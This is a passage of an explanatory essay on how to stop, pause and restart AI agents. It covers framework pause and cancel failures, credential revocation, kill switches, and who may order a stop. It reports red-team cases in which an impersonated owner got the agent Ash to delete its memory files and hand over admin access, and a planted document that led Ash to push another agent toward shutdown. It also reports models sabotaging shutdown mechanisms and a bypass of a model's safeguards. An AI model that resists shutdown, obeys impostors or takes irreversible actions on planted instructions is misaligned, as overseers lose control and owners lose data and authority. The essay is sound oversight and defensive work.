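Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 parallel actions due in the same step as the pause went ahead, while none of the 331 due in later steps did. The pause therefore takes effect only after the current step finishes. No one can reject those same-step actions in time, because they happen before the program can receive a decision.

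Cancelling had a similar problem. In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool could complete its action after the program had reported the work as cancelled. Khan found the same in Temporal, a system for running long tasks reliably. A Temporal tool that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and stopped before acting, while an otherwise identical tool that sent no reports still acted. A tool that runs for several minutes should therefore check for a stop just before it does anything irreversible.

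Time limits varied more. OpenAI's kit doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which is sensible because the developer learns of the problem before the agent runs. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished.

Resuming work can also duplicate actions. LangGraph and LangGraph.js repeat a step from its beginning once a person approves it, so an action placed before the pause, such as a payment, happens twice. Three of the other frameworks avoid this by saving completed work.

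Khan then tested the approval pause with real models in LangGraph, giving each of four models 100 attempts at each of three tasks. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the action that needed approval went ahead during the pause. This happened in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. The action went ahead whenever a model requested it together with other actions, and the models differed only in how often they did this. GPT-4o gave similar results in two other frameworks, with 121 failures in 300 runs in LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 in LangGraph.js.

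These numbers don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because Khan chose tasks that tend to produce it. On a separate set of customer service tasks written by others, the models usually took consequential actions one at a time. Newer models may also plan differently. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, but none described an action that went ahead while someone was deciding whether to allow it. Users may not have noticed, or may have blamed the tool. Still, a company shouldn't rely on a model to take actions one at a time, since a new model or a different task could change that.

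### A gate outside the agent

Khan's remedy is a small separate program called SoundGate. A tool needs permission from the gate before it sends an email or makes a payment. The gate holds any action that needs approval until someone decides, and permanently blocks any that they reject. It releases each action only once, so a repeated step can't pay the same invoice twice. After someone cancels a piece of work, the gate blocks all further actions from that work, including late requests from tools still running.

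With the gate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. The gate added about a thousandth of a second per action. Parallel branches could still run, but their actions had to wait at the gate.

A framework could also solve the problem itself, either by holding all parallel actions until a person decides, which would slow the agent down, or by including its own gate. But a company can use a separate gate with several frameworks and doesn't have to wait for each one to change. Khan designed the gate and the tests, but has released the gate as an installable package, so others can check how well it works.

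The gate can stop only actions that pass through it. If a developer connects the agent to the bank but forgets the gate, payments will go out unchecked. A safer arrangement, which Khan also built and tested, is to have the operating system block the tools from reaching anything on the network except the gate. A connection that bypasses the gate then fails the first time the agent tries to use it, and the developer can fix it. Actions that don't use the network, such as changing a shared file, need their own restrictions.

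A gate like this makes a good emergency stop, because one command can block everything the agent tries to do next. But SoundGate cancels one piece of work at a time, so if the agent's helpers are registered as separate pieces of work, the stop has to include them. The gate also can't undo an action it has released. If the owner presses Stop one second after it lets a payment through, she has to ask the bank to reverse the payment.

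### Credentials that still work after a stop

If an agent can get around the gate, the stop also has to take away its credentials. Many agents get access to accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorize a program without giving it her password. Revoking that access may not take effect immediately:

1. The owner authorizes the agent to use her company's payment service. An authorization server gives the program an *access token* that lasts, say, 60 minutes, and a *refresh token* that it can exchange for new access tokens.
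2. The program presents its access token with every action. The payment service checks the token's signature and expiry time itself, without contacting the authorization server.
3. The owner presses Stop, and an administrator revokes the refresh token. The program can no longer get new access tokens.
4. The payment service doesn't know this, so it accepts the current access token until it expires.

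If the program got a one-hour access token just before the stop and acts every 10 seconds, it can take 360 more actions. If the stop comes at a random moment in the token's life, the program can take about 180 more on average. Five-minute tokens reduce the maximum to 30, but the program then has to renew its token 12 times an hour and stops working if the authorization server is down for more than a few minutes.

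OAuth also has a standard way to revoke an access token before it expires, but this only helps if news of the revocation reaches the payment service. The service can check with the authorization server before every action that the token is still valid, which for this agent means 360 checks an hour. If the service instead caches each result for 30 seconds, it needs only about 120 checks an hour, but the agent can take about three actions after a stop.

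Another solution is for the authorization server to tell the service about the stop. The Shared Signals Framework, an online identity standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets one company notify others that a login session has ended or a credential has changed. If the notice arrives within five seconds, the agent has time for one more action at most. But both companies have to support the standard, and the service has to act on the notice. Short-lived tokens are still a useful backup in case a notice gets lost.

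Revoking tokens may not be enough, because an agent can hold other credentials. It may be logged in to a website through a browser, or use a key that never expires. It may also have created new keys or passed some to its helpers. The company should keep a list of the agent's credentials and how to disable each one, so that nobody has to search for them in an emergency.

### What current products can stop

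Okta, which manages logins for businesses, offers what it calls a kill switch for AI agents, but it is a manual procedure. According to Okta, administrators have to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless administrators revoke them.

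Nothing triggers the switch automatically, even if the agent breaks a company rule. Okta says it plans to add automatic triggers, and customers who need a fast response should meanwhile set up alerts and keep written instructions for staff. Suppose an administrator takes 15 minutes to see an alert and complete the three steps. An agent that acts every 10 seconds takes 90 actions in that time. If the administrator doesn't revoke the agent's 60-minute token, the agent may take up to 360 more.

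The security company CrowdStrike launched an AI kill switch in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the switch can block an agent's access to its models through an AI gateway, a checkpoint for traffic between agents and models. Controls over devices, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers were still in development. CrowdStrike (2026) described the switch as a quick way to control access to models and a foundation for wider containment.

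CrowdStrike (2026) goes further on a page about its autumn releases, saying that the switch shuts down malicious agents and stops them from running again anywhere in the organization. But CrowdStrike also warns that the page may describe features that aren't available yet, so a customer should test which of these the switch can do. Subin (2026) adds in the CNBC report *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* that a person has to decide whether to cut an agent off and whether to restore it.

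Cutting an agent off from its model stops it from planning anything new. But the program may still finish actions it has started, as Perez's list of six places suggests. If the program can reach another model without going through the gateway, it may be able to continue with that one.

Some agents have no documented stop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n could all act autonomously but had no documented stop. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, couldn't easily intervene while the agent was working on a task.

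Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behavior, so an agent without a documented stop may still have one, and a documented stop may let some actions through, as the controls in Khan's tests did. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

They also found that some business platforms offer only a way to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which makes a false freeze much more expensive. Suppose an agent in danger could do $5,000 of harm, and stopping it by mistake costs $100. Under the freezing rule, the company should stop it if the chance of danger is above 2%. If the only button stops 50 such agents, a mistake costs $5,000, and the company should wait until the chance is above 50%.

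Model providers can face the same problem on a much larger scale. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

### Stopping in a safe state

Even a stop that reaches every part of an agent can do harm if it comes at the wrong point in a task. The European Union's AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to have a stop that halts them "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act doesn't define a safe state.

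Chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. Cutting the power to a running plant can cause the explosion or leak the operator wanted to prevent, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Trained operators therefore shut a plant down in a set order. Automatic systems also bring it to a safe state if a measurement passes a limit, and many are designed to do the same if they lose power or their signal.

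Stopping a system can remove something that was keeping it safe. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with one locomotive running to maintain the pressure in its air brakes. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters reasonably shut it off. Air then slowly leaked out of the brakes, and the driver had set too few handbrakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

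If an agent controls the heating in a greenhouse on a frosty night, a stop that also turns off the heating will kill the plants. A safer stop leaves the heating to an ordinary thermostat. The right default therefore depends on the task. If the gate loses its connection to the person in charge, it should probably refuse new payments but keep the greenhouse warm.

The stop also needs protection from tampering. In 2017, investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it accidentally caused a shutdown. An agent that can change files or settings on its own server should not be able to change the gate, and neither should anyone who hijacks the agent.

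### Stopping halfway through a payment

Suppose the owner presses Stop after the invoice agent has sent the bank an $8,000 payment request but before the bank has replied. Normally, the agent would wait for confirmation, mark the invoice as paid and email the supplier. If the company shuts the program down immediately, the invoice will still be marked as unpaid even if the payment went through, and someone may pay it again.

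The company can avoid this by doing things in the following order:

1. The gate refuses all new actions from the agent and its helpers. This should take less than a second, and nobody needs to know what the agent was doing.
2. The company revokes the agent's credentials, in case one of its tools can bypass the gate.
3. It turns off scheduled tasks and automatic restarts.
4. It saves the logs, the list of unfinished actions and the payment's reference number.
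5. It shuts down the program and any tools or helpers that are still running.
6. An employee with a separate login asks the bank what happened to the payment. If it is still pending, she can try to cancel it. If it has gone through, she updates the company's records and, if the payment was wrong, asks the bank to try to get the money back. Nobody sends it again unless the bank confirms that the first attempt failed.
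7. The employee checks the records of the bank and other services for anything the agent did after the stop. The agent's own logs may leave out actions by a tool that kept running.

The first three steps are urgent and can be automatic. Saving the logs before shutting the program down makes it easier to work out what happened, but if the agent might tamper with the logs, the company should shut the program down first. The company can avoid this choice by continuously copying the logs to a place the agent can't change.

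The employee may have to decide whether to cancel a pending payment before she knows whether the agent was in danger. If cancelling a genuine payment would cost the company a $50 late fee, and letting a fraudulent one through would cost $8,000, she should cancel under the freezing rule if the chance of fraud is above about 0.6%.

For other tasks, stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. An agent that is switching a family's home insurance may have cancelled the old policy but not yet bought the new one. If someone stops it then, the family is uninsured, perhaps without knowing it. The developer can prevent this by having the agent buy the new policy before it cancels the old one. A stop at the worst moment then leaves the family paying for two policies until someone cancels one of them.

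## Who should be able to stop an AI agent

Even a stop that reaches every part of an agent is useless if the person who notices the danger isn't allowed to use it. A company could let anyone stop an agent, or only people who have proved their identity and authority. It could also allow a short, narrow pause on weak proof and require strong proof for a full stop. This last option seems best for most agents, though it works only if someone responds to the pause.

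### The case for an open stop

Perez imagines an agent that controls an oven and lets it overheat when only a child is in the kitchen. The child has no account and doesn't understand the system, so a login requirement would block the only person who could prevent a fire. Perez therefore argues that equipment run by agents should have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without credentials or technical knowledge.

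"Anyone present" is a much smaller group than "anyone". Only people in the kitchen can press a button on the oven, and a fire would hurt them first. Anyone in the world can press a button on a public web page, and a script could press it every second. Being in the room is weak proof, and agents that exist only as software often have no equivalent.

A workplace is somewhere in between. According to *Distributed Kill Switch*, an online guide to the practice, a talk by the consultancy Gartner in May 2026 described how Luyan Industries, a Chinese automotive electronics company, gave every employee a "one-vote veto" to stop a project or an agent's work. Brandon Gummer, one of the speakers, credited the veto with "tremendous business outcome improvements", but his claim is uncorroborated.

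Even junior employees should be able to stop an AI agent, because they may be the ones who spot its mistake. A clerk may know that a supplier closed last year, while the administrator who controls the agent sees only a normal payment. If the clerk has to file a ticket and wait, the agent may make dozens more payments. *Distributed Kill Switch* recommends that a stop take effect immediately and that the employee explain it afterward. The company should record who stopped the agent and review the decision, but not punish people by default. It should also train employees, since untrained staff may stop agents constantly or not realize that they can.

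### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's incident study gives some idea of whether too few people can stop AI systems. It covers 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and excludes 187 in which AI played only an incidental part. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified what, if anything, had stopped the system in each incident and whether anyone could have stopped it. Perez decided some of the disputed cases personally and settled the rest with rules fixed in advance.

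In the 241 incidents where something stopped the system, a built-in kill switch did so in only 32. Companies themselves withdrew 76 of the systems, government agencies stopped 58, courts stopped 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34.

In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

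The pattern is different for agents. Perez's figures imply that 82 of the 120 incidents involving agentic systems went unstopped. The technology to stop the agent was missing in 30 of these, and the legal authority in only five. In the other 47, someone could have stopped the agent but didn't.

Those 47 cases give open stops some support, though it is weak, because a second person might have used a stop that the first did not use. The two models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible. When they disagreed about whether a stop had been available or merely possible, and no other rule settled it, the study counted the stop as available. Perez also re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. Only six of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology involved software agents, while 23 involved vehicles or robots.

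The study also can't show how often people fail to stop AI systems in general, because a database of harms leaves out most cases in which someone stopped a system before it did damage. The number of cases that lacked legal authority is large partly because a rule put deepfakes and similar content in that group.

### A stranger with the owner's name

The best argument for authentication is that an agent that obeys anyone who seems plausible "can be commandeered as easily as halted", as Perez puts it. A company should check both who is asking and whether that person may order this particular stop. A real employee in marketing, for instance, probably shouldn't be able to shut down the agent that runs payroll.

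Perez's warning draws on an experiment from early 2026, described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to trick agents that had their own email accounts and used the chat service Discord. One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to Chris, the name of Ash's owner. Discord gives each account a permanent user ID, so Ash could tell that this wasn't Chris and refused again.

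The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name Chris. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation and didn't check the user ID. It accepted the researcher as its owner and responded to three kinds of request:

1. **Shutting down.** Shapira and colleagues' summary of the case has Ash complying, but in their screenshot it only begins to prepare a shutdown.
2. **Deleting files.** Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of its conversations with people.
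3. **Changing who was in charge.** The researcher changed Ash's name and reassigned administrator access.

The principle of freezing fast and handing over slowly would have allowed a pause at the first request. If the request came from Chris, Ash's owner, then Chris would have got the pause they needed. If it came from an impostor, the impersonation was itself a good reason to pause. This resembles the argument from possession, but anyone can copy a display name, so an impostor could request one pause after another. The pause should therefore be short, and Chris should be able to end it from the account with the right user ID.

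Deleting the files was neither a handover, since it gave the impostor no control, nor a freeze, since the owner might never get them back. An agent that checks only whether a request gives someone new powers would let the deletion through, so it also has to check whether the owner can undo the result. Ash should have required strong proof before deleting the files. As another safeguard, Perez suggests keeping deleted data recoverable for a time so that an authorised person can step in.

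Reassigning administrator access was a handover, so it should have required strong proof, a waiting period and a notice to Chris's known account, which would have exposed the impostor.

Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent its owner's permanent user ID, so that it can check the ID in every channel. This easy fix would have stopped the impersonator who copied the owner's name, but it works only on Discord and wouldn't help if someone stole the owner's account. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded this way, so the case shows that the attack can work but not how often.

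*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses the display-name case as a test scenario for *step-up authorization*, in which an agent needs further approval before a sensitive action. In another scenario, the agent describes the email its owner expects but sends the message to an attacker. Checking the owner's identity doesn't help there, because the real owner approves the wrong thing. Before an agent deletes files or changes who controls it, the owner should therefore see exactly which files or account the action affects, on a screen the agent can't alter.

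### An owner whom the agents might not believe

Strict authentication can also shut out the right person. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy. The email said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and asked the agents to stop listening to the impostor until Andy had recovered the accounts. Both agents refused. They asked for confirmation from Andy's Discord account, which the email had said was compromised, and considered the matter settled when they got it.

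The agents were right that the email was false, but a thief in control of the Discord account would have given them the same answer. The agents also rejected other kinds of proof the researcher offered, including a photograph. Shapira and colleagues point out that an owner who really was locked out would then have no way to regain the agents' trust.

The sender of the email had asked for a freeze, in which the agents would ignore an account that might be compromised but wouldn't have to obey anyone new. Doug and Mira could have held back anything irreversible for an hour while someone called Andy on a number registered in advance. Ignoring the Discord account completely would have gone too far, because anyone with an email address could then cut Andy off from the agents.

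### Escalator buttons and train alarms

Public emergency stops offer some evidence of how people use a stop that anyone can press. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

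The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. In July, the same escalator trapped another rider, and this time someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign or the news of McCluskey's death may have helped, but two accidents are too few to tell. The first accident does show that letting everyone press a stop button doesn't guarantee that someone will.

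Training doesn't guarantee that people will stop when they should. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. Letting only experts stop an AI agent may therefore reduce false alarms without ensuring that anyone acts when there is a real problem.

Publicizing a stop control also makes misuse more likely. Officials in Washington, DC, once avoided drawing attention to escalator stop buttons because they feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. They ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

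Greater Anglia, an English train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. These caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. We can't tell whether letting anyone use the alarms does more harm than good without a count of the genuine emergencies.

Modern British trains let any passenger pull the alarm but limit the harm if the alarm is false. Pulling it at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, the train keeps moving while the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

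A weakness of this arrangement is that passengers may not know whether anyone has heard them. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 of them, including some children, climbed out onto the track. Something similar happened at Clapham Common in 2023, when around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves off the train.

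The person who receives an alarm can also misread it. In 2014, control room staff at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas saw high-pressure alarms and blamed a common, long-standing problem. The real cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers. An alarm that only informs an expert is therefore a poor substitute for a stop if the expert is likely to explain the danger away. A stop button for an agent should immediately show what it has paused and who is checking, and the pause should last until that person has checked.

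### More proof for a longer stop

California's rules for oil refineries divide the power to stop in a similar way. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. *Distributed Kill Switch* proposes that many people should be able to block a single action or end a single task, but only a few should be able to pause an agent across the whole company.

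A company could combine these ideas as follows, though it would have to adjust the times to its own work:

| Proof | What it allows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the room, or any employee's login | A pause on payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo | 10 minutes |
| A principal's usual login | A stop to everything the agent does for that principal | Until the principal lifts it |
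| An administrator's login and a second factor | A full stop, including helpers and credentials | Until the company has investigated |
| The owner's login and second factor, plus a waiting period | Deleting the agent's memory or changing its owner | Permanently |

Under the freezing rule, a short pause can be justified with little evidence. Suppose a business loses $2,000 for every day without its agent, and a hijacked agent would do $5,000 of harm. A ten-minute pause costs about $14, so it is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 0.3%. A full-day stop costs $2,000, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 29%. If one in 50 employee reports (2%) is right, the business should pause the agent after each report but not stop it for the day.

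The pause prevents harm only if someone checks the agent before the pause ends. If that happens half the time, the pause prevents $2,500 of harm on average and the threshold rises to about 0.6%, well below one in 50. But if the report comes at 3 a.m. and nobody is on duty, a ten-minute pause only delays a hijacked agent. A business without a night shift could let overnight pauses last until morning for any work that can wait, such as paying invoices. It would also have to limit repeated pauses, as with other open freezes.

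The same distinction applies to messages people send to an agent. The agent can usually comply with an unverified request to send no more emails that day, because the owner loses little if the request is fake, but it should insist on proof before it agrees to ignore its spending limit.

A developer could write this rule into a model's instructions, but a company shouldn't rely on the model to follow it. Perez describes tests in which Schlatter and colleagues ran 13 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, more than 100,000 times. Some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most resisted more often when they were told this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over a user's messages.

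Ash had the opposite problem: it agreed to stop too easily and then didn't follow through. It had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them pressed it to make amends. Ash offered one concession after another and eventually agreed to leave the Discord server. It said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept replying whenever someone new addressed it. When Chris said it could stay, it agreed at once. The gate or another control outside the agent should therefore also decide whether a stop request is valid.

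### Agents that are dangerous to stop

A graded stop works less well when even ten minutes without the agent could be disastrous. In July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff and AI agents stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. If the intruders had been able to pause the defending agents with a plausible message, they might have got much further.

Attackers have the clearest reason to want a freeze when an agent defends a network. Requests to stop it are likely to come when a pause would do the most harm, so the company can't treat a false request as a random mistake that does an average amount of harm. A request backed by weak proof should therefore alert the security staff without pausing the agent. The company could require two administrators to approve a complete stop, and it should keep the agent's existing blocks in place until a person has reviewed them.

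Trading agents need a quick stop, because an agent can sell a whole portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. But a pause at the wrong moment can also lose money. If the agent has bought shares and is about to buy insurance against a fall in their price, a pause leaves the owner without that protection.

It may be better to let a paused agent make only small trades, within limits the owner set in advance, than to let it close positions but not open new ones. The second rule would reduce the risk in most cases, but a hijacked agent could still sell everything. The company should also record who asked for the pause, since a rival could profit by requesting one just before prices move.

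When an agent supports a patient, the people at the bedside are often the first to notice that something is wrong. Suppose an agent adjusts the rate at which a pump delivers a drug, and a visitor sees the patient becoming drowsy. The visitor should be able to press a button, which could return the pump to a rate that a doctor has approved for emergencies and call a nurse. The button shouldn't simply turn off the pump, because the patient may need the drug. Much as with a train alarm, the visitor reports the danger and a trained person decides what to do next.

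All three examples depend on a safe fallback. If a hospital has no approved rate and no nurse available, changing who can stop the agent won't make stopping it safe.

### When principals disagree

An agent's principals may disagree about whether it should stop. Suppose an airline's agent is rebooking hundreds of passengers after a cancelled flight, and one of them stops it because it is about to send her to the wrong city. If her stop halts every rebooking, the other passengers may be stranded. If the airline can overrule her, the agent may spend her money on a flight she doesn't want.

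Each principal should be able to stop only what they are responsible for. The passenger can stop anything the agent does with her booking or her card, and the airline can't overrule her. The airline can stop the agent for all its passengers, and the developer can stop the model for all its customers. Nobody has to decide which principal ranks highest, because any one of them can order a stop within their own area.

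This works less well when principals share control of the same thing. If two business partners use one agent to manage a joint account, and one thinks a payment is fraudulent while the other thinks it is urgent, the agent can't satisfy both. A short pause is usually the better default, since they can still make the payment afterward. But if a house purchase will fall through at noon unless the payment arrives, a pause at 11:55 decides in favor of the partner who objected. The partners could avoid this by agreeing in advance which payments neither of them can pause alone.

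### When one agent stops another

Agents can sometimes notice a problem before people do. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When the two later discussed the request, Doug warned Mira that it looked like an attempt to manipulate them, and Mira asked Andy for guidance. A warning like this does little harm if it is wrong.

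Letting agents shut each other down is riskier. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and store a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, added a holiday called "Agents' Security Test Day", on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. Ash then tried to make an agent called Flux shut down by sending it a manipulative email. If Ash had been able to stop other agents directly, it wouldn't have needed to persuade Flux.

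A company should treat a stop request from another agent as weak evidence that a stop is needed, even if that agent signed the request with a secure key. The key shows which agent sent the request, but not whether someone has manipulated that agent. The request could trigger a ten-minute pause and alert a person, and only a person should be able to extend the pause.

Requests from two agents may be no better evidence than a request from one. The agents Doug and Mira reassured each other that they had handled the email about Andy correctly, but both were relying on the same Discord account. A second agent adds more if it has its own source of information. For example, a fraud-monitoring agent could check payments against the bank's records instead of reading the paying agent's description of them.

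## How to give a stopped agent its authority back

A company that has stopped an agent must decide whether and how to restart it, and the law offers very little guidance. Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop an AI system or to make a stop possible. None specifies who may authorize a restart or what evidence they need. The decision can therefore fall to whoever most wants the agent running, such as a manager with a backlog of orders.

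### What the law requires before a restart

One of the seven is the EU's AI Act, which gives several parties the power to stop a high-risk system. The person overseeing it must be able to press a stop button. The organization using it must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. National authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled. Since 2 August 2026, according to Perez, they can also act against a dangerous system that meets all the Act's requirements. The European Commission can order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model, and a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

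Suppose a nurse notices that a system for ranking emergency patients has put a man with chest pain at the back of the queue, and the hospital suspends the system. The hospital has to inform the system's supplier and the national authority. Under the Act, it can't use the system again while it still has reason to think the system is dangerous. But the Act doesn't name anyone who must agree that the danger has passed, so the hospital could decide that by itself the next morning.

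Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, comes closer to a rule on restarting. After a serious incident, the authorities can suspend a system and demand a reassessment. But Perez found no rule in it on who decides whether the system is fit to return.

The main American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a powerful AI system after certain incidents. These include a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down, or unintended behavior that kills at least ten people. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify the company's compliance, for instance by an audit.

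The bill covers the return of authority much less well. Suppose a company receives an order on 1 March and fixes the problem by 20 March. Its 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider ran out on 3 March, before the fix was ready. If it did ask, the order stayed in force meanwhile, and five days without a reply counted as a refusal. The company can go to court until 30 April, but the court would be reviewing an order that may have been right on 1 March. The company has no set way to show that the danger is over, and if it restarts without permission, it risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A small amendment would help by having the auditors who verify the stop also check the fix.

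The bill may not become law soon. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced it with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January. Democrats will then control the House, and Lieu will be the fourth most senior Democrat there. President Trump could still veto the bill. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalls that he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, but notes that AI is one of the few areas where the parties cooperate.

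### How regulators returned grounded aircraft to service

Aviation has a much better developed procedure for returning dangerous machines to service. On 13 March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, because an instant stop would have been worse. The FAA acted within days of the second crash, before anyone had formally established the cause, but China had already grounded the aircraft on 11 March and Europe on 12 March.

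The return took 20 months. The problem involved an automated flight-control system, its sensor, what pilots knew about the system, and how the FAA had certified the aircraft. Boeing therefore had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and regulators had to review the result. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, but a separate directive required a set of specified fixes on each aircraft before it could fly again. Airlines therefore knew exactly what they had to do, and inspectors could check whether they had done it.

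The FAA also grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013, after two battery incidents. Airlines could fly it again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. Perez points out that neither grounding had an end date, and that the aircraft could return once the risk was removed, even if investigators hadn't finished their work. If a company knows that a web page hijacked its agent but can't find the page, it could likewise restart the agent without web access and keep looking.

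A stop that ends on a fixed date has the opposite weakness, because it ends whether or not the danger has gone. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the ban and replaced it with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. If each rig had been allowed to resume work once it passed an inspection, the safe ones could have returned sooner, and any unsafe one would have stayed shut even after six months.

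### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-known return of an AI system to service had no published conditions. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organizations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities.

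The government moved quickly once it learned of this. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours early on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

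The order was an export control on foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic had no quick way to cut off only them. A narrower access restriction, prepared in advance, could have let many other users keep their access. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could use those instead.

The return came in stages:

1. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations.
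2. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials were close to allowing Fable back. It had by then been offline for 15 days.
3. On 30 June, the government lifted the export controls on Fable.
4. On 1 July, Fable returned worldwide through Anthropic's own products, with cloud providers to follow. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos.

Mythos, the more dangerous version, came back first. Its users were a few dozen known organizations that defend networks and needed it urgently, and the government could hold them to account more easily than it could the public. A staged return can therefore begin with a few trusted users as well as with a few harmless powers.

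Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stopped the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users got back a slightly less useful model. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

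It is hard to judge whether the public needed to lose Fable for almost 19 days. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all could reproduce the one working exploit in the Amazon report. If that is right, the suspension prevented little harm. But Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, and the government never published the order or its reasons.

The lack of stated conditions was a problem no matter who was right. An airline could look up which fixes a 737 MAX needed, but Anthropic had to find out what would satisfy the government while its model was offline. Anthropic's promises about future models go well beyond the reported bypass, and an outsider can't tell whether they were a condition of restoring Fable. A regulator that can block a product indefinitely without naming conditions can ask for almost anything. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online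 after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Perez proposes that each emergency order state its reasons, the conditions for resuming, and who may certify that those conditions have been met. The order should expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary, and the affected companies should be able to get a prompt review.

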